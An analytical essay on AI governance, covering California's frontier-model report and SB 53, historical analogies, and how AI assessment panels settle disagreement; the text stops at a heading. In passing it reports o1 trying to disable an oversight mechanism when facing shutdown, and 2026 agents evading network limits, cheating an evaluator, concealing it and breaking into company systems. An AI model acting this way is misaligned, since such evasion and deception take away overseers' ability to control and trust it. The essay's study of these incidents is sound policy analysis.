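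The tobacco case concerns hidden evidence. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one in 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their own privately funded research confirmed the danger. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. In 1966 the federal government began to require a mild one-line warning on each packet, which the companies had lobbied for over anything stronger. The federal rule overrode tougher state efforts. South Dakota, for example, had considered a skull and crossbones. The companies' files became public largely through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over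 the first 25 years.

The energy case is similar. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming, and 63% to 83% of their projections proved accurate. Around 1980 an engineer told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risk and misrepresented prominent scientists' views. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should check what an industry says about its own hazards, and that simulations can justify action before the harm occurs. To support the second point, they cite the Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government, which estimated that unchecked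 climate change would cost at least 5% of GDP a year and preventing it about 1%.

Other accounts date the deception differently. According to testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the industry stayed silent until the climate scientist James Hansen testified to Congress in 1988, and only then began a campaign of doubt. *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* (Franta, Patakota and Rutherford, 2026) likewise finds that oil companies knew by the 1980s about the likely damage to coral reefs and later paid for efforts to minimise it. The 1980 booklet suggests that the shift from silence to deception was less abrupt than the testimony implies. The dates matter because a duty to publish works against silence, but countering a campaign of doubt requires someone independent to check the claims.

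In both industries, the independent science was already public, but governments were still slow to act. Doctors published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the oil companies' projections of global warming agreed with academic ones. The cases therefore support independent checking and protection against lobbying more strongly than they support disclosure alone. The report partly acknowledges this by calling transparency necessary but insufficient.

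The case for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco. Any epidemiologist could study smokers, but only a company can say what it found inside a model it has not released. If the company keeps quiet, there may be no outside research to contradict it.

The report uses three shorter examples of successful regulation to argue that safety rules need not ruin an industry. Pesticide law combines safety reviews with emergency exemptions, grants and fines, and California's farms still took in $59.4 billion in 2023. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair without stopping people from building houses. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and federal law required belts in new cars from 1968. Officials estimate that belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year, though as late as 1984, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The report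 also warns that a state can regulate a building inside its borders much more easily than software, and that no individual precaution, like wearing a seat belt, lets a person opt out of AI's effects on society.

### What changed between March and June

The working group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments through an online form until 8 April. The previous December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had said it might also hold workshops and remote sessions. The form had five main questions, all optional. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. It published the final version on 17 June, with a list of the changes and a summary of the comments that gave no names.

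Some organisations published their letters, so their requests can be compared with the list. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, pointed out that the draft had weighed transparency against privacy, security and trade secrets but had not dealt with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make anyone speak. The final report has a paragraph on this, which advises legislators that mandates stand up better in court when the required information is factual and uncontroversial. CDT (2025) also asked for transparency rules that are tied to specific objectives, actionable and focused on outcomes. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, complained in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that the draft considered open models too narrowly. The final text says more about them, though still within the chapter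 on transparency.

The changes match the comments in content and timing, but other respondents or reviewers may have made the same points, and the group did not say whose comment led to which change.

The final report did not adopt other requests. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, disputed that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy insurance. The final text still suggests insurance without mentioning liability alongside it. The Greenlining Institute (2025), which campaigns for communities of color, wanted agencies to design AI systems together with the people they affect, but the list of changes includes nothing like this. The App Association (2025), which represents small software firms, thought the focus on training data might be excessive, but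 data acquisition is still the first item in the report's list of things to disclose.

The respondents disagreed about thresholds. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) called training compute "an excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a law should cover. Others wanted the group to dismiss compute more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism but still said that legislators, if they use compute at all, should use it as a low-effort first screen.

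Events also changed the text. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The June report cites both and says the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since March.

The choice of cases, however, did not change after the consultation. The draft was already built on consumer products, energy and the internet, according to a response that the nonprofit Fathom (2025) published on 1 April. Some respondents objected that AI companies volunteer far more safety information than tobacco or oil companies ever did. Others said the report left out policy failures, and proposed different cases. The group wrote that it maintained different views on many of the critiques.

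### From the principles to SB 53

Wiener set out another bill, SB 53, in February 2025, before the draft report. At that point it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July, a month after the final report, he added disclosure and reporting requirements. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

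Public records give ample evidence that the report influenced the bill as a whole. The legislative findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), cite the report by name. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the report's recommendations. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) called the law responsive to those recommendations and published a statement in which the report's authors said that the law moved California towards their principles. All of these people had reasons to stress the connection. Wiener, for example, needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt, and citing the governor's own experts could help him get it. Their statements also provide little evidence of where any single provision came from.

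| What SB 53 does | Nearest advice in the report | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Disclose safety practices | Wiener added it after the report, but SB 1047 contained a version |
| The framework covers how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders | Disclose this, in very similar terms | Close resemblance in wording |
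| Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public may | Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Close resemblance in design; SB 1047 covered developers' reports only |
| Employees who warn of catastrophic risk get legal protection | Protect whistleblowers | In the bill before the draft report |
| The law covers models above 10^26 training operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Do not rely on compute alone; avoid generic measures of company size | Runs against the second half of the advice |
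| A state department recommends updates to the definitions | Build in ways to revise thresholds | Resemblance, in a weak form |
| California plans CalCompute | None | In the bill before the draft report |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general revise the definitions directly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can enact them.

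The revenue test is the law's clearest departure from the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who warned that company size is a poor guide because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, but left that to later legislation. This was the easier choice politically because it spares start-ups.

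The law also adopts much more of "trust" than of "verify". Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law omits the legal safe harbour for independent researchers that the report discussed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the main duties as disclosing risk practices, explaining how the company sets and assesses risk thresholds, and reporting incidents. If the tobacco case shows that companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available, it supports outside verification more than the company disclosure that California has mostly adopted so far.

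The report's authors also probably used the historical cases to justify ideas they already held, rather than to arrive at the recommendations. In 2023, some of them had already urged the federal government to set up adverse event reporting for AI, as the report acknowledges in a footnote. Before the working group had written anything, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) called for continuous monitoring of real-world harm and a protocol for reporting early warnings. Using history as justification is respectable, but the ideas also need other support.

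### Testing an analogy

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught officials at Harvard. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advises officials to write down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before relying on the parallel. It also advises them to separate what is known about the present from what is unclear or presumed. The method rarely settles an argument, but it shows which part of the comparison the argument depends on.

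Tobacco companies' internal research resembles AI companies' mostly in the incentives behind it. In both industries, the seller knows more about the product than anyone else and loses money if the news is bad. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that AI firms do a large share of AI safety research and have become increasingly opaque about the results. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on tobacco, drug and chemical companies to identify four types of practice by which AI firms could keep risk information from outsiders. On lobbying, the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 patterns of corporate capture that researchers found in news coverage, similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. That study covers influence over policy and does not show that any firm has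 buried a finding of harm.

Tobacco and AI differ greatly. Deaths from smoking can be counted, while the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened. AI companies also publish embarrassing results about their own products, and no cigarette maker of the 1950s published anything comparable on its own initiative. For example, OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of trials in which it was given signs that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

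The most important unknown is what the companies have found and not published. On a 2024 transparency index, the major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release. CDT observed that some of them were becoming less open under competitive pressure. No incriminating AI documents have emerged so far, but this is weak evidence of innocence because the tobacco files stayed private for decades.

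The comparison shows that AI companies have a motive and an opportunity to hide information, but not that they are hiding any. The California report says explicitly that it does not mean to suggest they share the tobacco companies' motives. The comparison can still justify a disclosure rule. Such a rule would add fairly little work for honest companies, since they already produce most of the information for internal use, and it would make it illegal for dishonest ones to withhold that information.

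The nuclear comparison supports less. Gladstone AI warned in its action plan for the State Department that advanced AI could destabilise global security in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons. Several of the plan's proposals, such as the breakout timeline, have nuclear precedents.

With both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, rival states fear falling behind, a mistake could be irreversible, and developers depend on a scarce physical input that governments can track (enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons, advanced chips for AI).

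But each new nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it for almost nothing. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance also keeps falling, while physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Governments built the bomb for one purpose, but companies build AI for customers who use it for nearly everything, so strict control of AI sacrifices far more benefits. No one knows how long chips will remain a bottleneck or at what level of capability a system would become hard to control.

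By this reasoning, the nuclear precedent supports keeping track of chips before and during training. It is of little use once a dangerous model's weights have leaked, and it doesn't help estimate the probability that such a model would cause a catastrophe.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. This is true, but the prediction rests on a theory that physicists had tested in the laboratory, and even they were unsure how large the explosion would be. Before the first explosion in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the yield, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons. AI has no comparable theory that connects a model's training to the harm it will do, and the same report calls the field's scientific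 foundations immature. The nuclear example shows that harm can in principle be predicted before it is observed, but it doesn't show how far this is possible for AI.

### Cases chosen for their endings

Readers already know that the dangers the tobacco and oil companies concealed turned out to be real, so the early warnings look more reliable than they could have at the time.

Suppose 100 technologies attract early warnings, and ten of the warnings prove right. A historian who starts from the ten disasters will find a correct warning before each one, but an official who hears a new warning and knows nothing else about it should give it only a 10% chance of being right. The same problem arises with secrecy. Most companies, including those with harmless products, keep their internal research confidential, so an assessor can learn little from a secretive firm in a disaster story without ordinary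 firms to compare it with.

Bommasani and colleagues chose their main cases by looking for critical junctures at which regulation could have changed the outcome. This is sensible for finding missed opportunities, but it excludes by design the cases in which regulation would have made no difference or done harm. They introduce their three short examples as rules that struck the right balance, so every case in the set shows regulation as either needed but absent or present and successful.

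A more balanced set would have included some false alarms. In 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier in New Jersey. Health officials, remembering the 1918 pandemic, persuaded President Gerald Ford to try to vaccinate the entire country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the programme within three months, after reports of a paralysing nerve disorder among the vaccinated. Neustadt co-wrote a study of the affair that became a standard warning about reasoning from a single vivid precedent.

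Genetic engineering is a milder case of exaggerated alarm. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 called for strict precautions in experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the next year. The agency gradually relaxed the guidelines as the work proved safer than many had feared. The alarm did limited damage, largely because the guidelines were easy to loosen.

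How sure officials need to be before acting depends on the cost of prevention and the size of the loss it would avert, so past false alarms don't prove that they should wait. To illustrate with the Stern Review's figures, if prevention costs 1% of GDP and fully averts a loss of 5%, it is worth paying for once the chance of that loss exceeds 20%. If the loss would be 20% of GDP, the threshold falls to 5%. For advanced AI, there are no agreed figures for the cost of prevention or the size of the loss, and historical cases cannot supply the probability.

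### Cases as a guide to design

The best defence of California's approach is that a legislator often doesn't need a probability. One who has decided to collect accident reports needs to know how to word the duty to report, who should receive the reports and how people will evade the duty. Legislators can learn this from past schemes even if nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is.

By this test, the report's most useful history is in its later chapters rather than in its discussion of cigarettes and oil. Medical reporting systems show that people often fail to report adverse events even when the law requires it, so a new system needs incentives. Aviation's confidential reporting system provides one by giving people who report safety problems some protection from punishment. Other schemes defined incidents so broadly that important reports were lost among trivial ones, so the group recommends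 starting with a narrow definition. Reporting systems can also be expensive. The federal scheme for reporting cyber incidents is expected to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

Unlike the three main cases, these examples compare one policy tool across several industries and include its failures. They are also close enough to the decision at hand that differences between industries matter less. A hospital and an AI company have little in common, but employees of both will hesitate to report a mistake if they might lose their jobs for it.

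One example from AI is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which in effect let employers decide whether it covered them. Researchers found that very few published the required audits. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a reason to choose thresholds that an outsider can verify. SB 53 partly meets that standard. Annual revenue is fairly easy to check, at least for a listed company, but an outsider will usually have to ask the developer or whoever runs its data centres whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

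## How do international scientific panels settle disagreement?

California's working group could tell its critics it disagreed and publish anyway. This is harder for an international panel, because governments listen to it partly for the range of countries and disciplines its members come from, and such a varied group rarely agrees on everything. A panel can let one person decide the final text, negotiate until no member strongly objects to the wording, ask governments to approve each sentence, or publish the disagreement. The same evidence can produce quite different documents under these procedures, so readers need to know which one the panel used.

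Two bodies now assess advanced AI for governments around the world. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

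### A chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the written rules for the Safety Report. The chair decides the report's scope, writers and content, including the final wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from the countries at the Bletchley summit and one from the United Nations, meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

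A government's nominee cannot block a finding but can object to it in a footnote. This gives the chair a reason to compromise, since a footnote from a major power's nominee would weaken the report abroad. But nominees don't have to object, so a page without a footnote may mean that everyone agreed, or that someone disagreed and decided a public dispute was not worth the trouble.

The rules forbid policy recommendations, which keeps arguments about bans and licences out of the drafting. They also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves so quickly. Bengio later told reporters, for example, that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two to complete, while the systems keep improving. The writers therefore have to review newer work themselves, and the chair can overrule them. Choosing sources probably settles more disagreements than the footnotes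 do, because a paper the writers leave out never becomes the subject of a dispute.

Formally, these rules covered only the two versions of the first report, and their authors wanted a review before any later edition. The change log for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page runs to July 2025 and records a new list of advisers but no new rules. The description of who is in charge did change in the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership, and also that the chair has ultimate responsibility. Both statements can be true if Bengio, the chair, never had to overrule his writers, but it is unclear from them whose view would have prevailed in a dispute.

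The 2026 edition lists 29 countries and three international organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN) as having nominated advisers. The United States, which attended the Bletchley summit, is not on the list, but the list begins with "including" and so may be incomplete. An American absence would matter because US institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to figures the UN panel cites. The nominees gave only technical feedback. A country without a nominee loses a chance to correct errors, and its government can more easily ignore the result.

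Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the nominees, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among the 18 industry reviewers. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a company can dispute the text but cannot veto it.

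Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the subject. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say the narrower scope complements the UN panel's work and lets them concentrate on a field where uncertainty is high. It also means that over 30 nominees don't have to argue about how problems such as bias and privacy compare with loss of control.

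The edition presents scenarios for how far AI will advance by 2030, the question that divides experts most. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Hinton and Narayanan could presumably both accept this honest description of the possibilities, but it doesn't show how the writers' opinions divide among the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasting work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios more specific.

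### Forty members without a rule for dissent

The UN panel has no equivalent of the chair's final say. Its 40 members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve three-year terms, at most two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 names after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. During the appointment, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

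The resolution that set up the UN's AI panel does not define consensus or provide for members who disagree. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically expedient. The developing countries wanted a limited link through which governments could give the panel guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore had to work out the rules of procedure themselves.

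The panel's members had little time to settle disagreements. At their first meeting, on 3 March, Secretary-General António Guterres told them that they would set their working methods and priorities and deliver an assessment "in the span of a few months", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, later said that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

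In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the result as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. When Ressa presented it on 1 July, she instead called it "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the members' concern, according to the United Nations transcript. She said that with 40 scientists, the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, so a panel works towards a middle position.

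The two descriptions don't match. If everyone had to accept every sentence, the report would set a minimum level of concern, and a minister could assume that most members were at least that worried. If members could put up with sentences they disagreed with, some passages may go further than some members would, and a reader can't tell which ones.

A minimum that every panel member accepts can be true and still hide how high most members' estimates are. Suppose 30 members put the chance of some serious harm at 20% or more and ten put it at 2%. The highest lower limit that all 40 can sign is "at least 2%", which doesn't show that three-quarters of the panel think the harm is at least ten times more likely than that. An upper limit that everyone could accept would also hide the ten sceptics' low estimates.

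The panel does report conflicting evidence in places. For example, it notes that young American workers in jobs exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect, and it suggests that different institutions explain the gap. It also lists seven areas where it could not draw confident conclusions:

- productivity across whole economies
- the labour market
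- malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state actors
- energy, water and other resources
- the supply chain for AI
- whether governance measures work
- long-term effects on individuals and societies

This list is useful to a research funder, but it doesn't separate ignorance from disagreement. When the panel writes that something is "poorly understood", all 40 members could be unsure, or half could be sure of one answer and half of another.

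When reporters pressed the co-chairs on the panel's refusal to recommend policy, Bengio said that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the truth. In practice, the two are hard to separate. For example, the report calls platforms for dialogue among developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes one based at the United Nations as a promising option. Bradley McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political choice, and that the panel treats the worldwide spread of AI as desirable.

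Compromise can also affect definitions. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. Salvaggio finds that the panel's version does more to obscure the people who design and train the systems. It describes machines that perceive, learn and act, but does not mention developers. He acknowledges that elsewhere in the report, in a bullet point on page 38, the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Readers are more likely to copy the definition than that bullet point. The panel's forty members may find it easier to agree on a description of machines than on who is responsible for them.

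### What the climate panel does differently

Journalists and diplomats often compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help define the questions, experts write the chapters, and government delegates then approve a summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists are present during the approval and can resist changes that their chapters don't support. Under the IPCC's principles, governments try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request.

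A government that has approved every line of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the summary later. But line-by-line approval also requires 195 governments to negotiate the wording. After the 2014 session on ways to limit emissions, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. The chapter itself was unchanged, but few ministers read the full chapters. Bengio told reporters that people who had seen such negotiations had advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart.

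The procedure is also slow. Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review. If the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double ten to eighteen times in six years, so AI assessors cannot simply copy the IPCC's timetable.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
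|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate, the IPCC's elected scientific leaders select |
| Who settles the text | The chair, under the 2024 rules | The members, by broad consensus | Scientists for the chapters, governments for the summary |
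| What a dissenter can do | Ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix | The founding resolution has no rule | A government can ask for its view to go on record |
| How members' interests are handled | The rules call for openness about contributors' interests | Members must disclose them; the first report prints no declarations | Members disclose them in confidence to a standing committee |
| Time | About a year between the two full editions | About six weeks to write the first report | Six to seven years per cycle |

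Other panels can adopt the IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty more easily than its diplomacy. The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high. It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. But in experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, readers took "very likely" to mean considerably less than 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

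Panels that use confidence terms can still be too cautious. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because their profession values restraint. One of their examples is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The projection left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC found no agreed basis for estimating them. The IPCC stated this omission plainly, but many readers still took 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2013, the IPCC included ice flow and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres.

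The IPCC's temperature projections have held up well over the same decades, so caution does not distort all findings equally. It distorts them most when a process is poorly understood and could have very large effects, as is the case with the worst AI risks. But experts can also collectively overstate a risk, particularly if those who volunteer for a panel on AI risk are more worried than their colleagues. There is no record of outcomes for AI panels that would show whether they tend to understate or overstate risk.

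### One finding, written twice

The UN panel's July findings about control over AI systems could be condensed into a smoothed consensus like this:

> AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests, evidence of such behaviour is accumulating, and there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

Every part of this is defensible, but it combines an observation, a trend and a judgement about the state of the art without showing how certain each one is. An IPCC-style version might read as follows, with the confidence levels, the vote and the minority's reasoning invented for illustration.

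> AI systems have violated explicit safety instructions in laboratory tests (high confidence: robust evidence, high agreement). They have also done so outside the laboratory (medium confidence: few documented cases, high agreement about what happened). Known methods cannot guarantee control over systems much more autonomous than today's (high confidence). A severe loss of control is likely unless these methods improve (low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement). Nine of the 40 members think the tests exaggerate the danger because researchers design them to provoke misbehaviour. These members expect ordinary security measures to contain such behaviour, but would reconsider if an agent escaped from a well-secured system during normal use.

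The second version is more useful to an official because it shows that the members disagree about the consequences, not the laboratory results, and specifies what new evidence would change the minority's view.

New evidence did come soon after the real report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in September. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent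 evaluation group.

In the invented example, the incident would raise confidence in the second sentence, but the minority could still dissent because the containment was poor. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledged both readings in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" and immediate lesson, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief explains that making such a system more competent can worsen the problem, because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

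The September brief is closer to the second version than the July report was. The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and refuses to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. The brief still doesn't report how many members lean towards each reading. Because the panel published within weeks of the event, the brief came out as an advance unedited version and with less scientific scrutiny than annual reports receive, a difference Oweke notes for thematic briefs in general.

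Members emphasized different points when they spoke to the press that day. The press release said that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". At the launch, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about former AI company staff who had predicted human extinction. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the second. These statements are compatible, but a government would learn more from a written account of where the members disagree than from comparing their interviews.

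Panels have good reasons not to print every disagreement. Members would have to negotiate each confidence level, and a panel that writes in six weeks may not have the time. People who want delay can also use a minority view, as the tobacco companies used doubt. An AI company could cite the dissent of nine members out of 40 as proof that the science is unsettled. Such misuse is harder if the panel reports how many members dissented, why, and what evidence would change their minds. Withholding the names would protect members whose governments or employers might object, but readers then couldn't check whether the dissenters shared an employer.

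### The case against the preliminary report

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it on these and other grounds in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that the panel, which has a mandate to document consensus and disagreements, presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They ask it to publish its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority positions, to use calibrated language about confidence, and to set competing scientific views side by side. The invented example above follows these requests fairly closely. They are the most practical part of the criticism because the panel could meet them without permission from any government.

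Their second complaint concerns conflicts of interest. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but it doesn't give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind. Members must disclose their own interests when nominated and throughout their service, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish what they disclose, and the report contains no declarations. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

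Some panel members have commercial interests in AI. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a big American technology company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) sets out an alternative design, in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The initiative's related *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the expert committee and let companies advise it through a council of their own. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude people with inside knowledge of the leading systems. If such people are to sit on a panel, the public needs to know about their shares and contracts.

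In September, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ties to investors do not show that anyone changed what the panel wrote. But if the panel had fully disclosed the ties in July, it could have explained them before a newspaper reported them.

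Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they handle interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in advance of reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour the most open model for the UN panel. They disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network.

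They also ask whether governments filter the panel's findings. On paper, governments do not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims full discretion over its report's content, and says in its FAQ that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Its agenda is less clearly protected, because the panel says in its preliminary report that it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. The secretariat is another weak point. Oweke writes that governments did not want to leave it to the UN's technology office, which has its own policy aims, but that office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other UN agencies.

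Two complaints concern substance. The first is that the panel warns readers about companies that test their own products but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. The second is that it never explains why it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members.

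The second charge is partly a matter of taste. The report covers seven domains, including human rights, culture and child safety. Ressa thought its firmest claims were in the section on rights and democracy, while McNeil thought the report too favorable to spreading AI. A balanced text and one that members assembled by trading paragraphs can both attract complaints from opposing sides. Without an account of how the members chose and ranked their topics, an outsider cannot distinguish the two.

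Tucker and colleagues published after the July briefing, so the co-chairs were not replying to them, but Ressa had already given the best available defence of the July method. Scientists who had been strangers in February looked at the same evidence from every region and, by her account, reached the same conclusions. For governments that distrust one another, this agreement may be worth more than a list of disputes. The panel could still say where the agreement ends. The next annual report is due in time for a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* announcement. The members will have more than six weeks to write it, so they will have less excuse for leaving out the limits of their agreement.

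### Two reports with one chair

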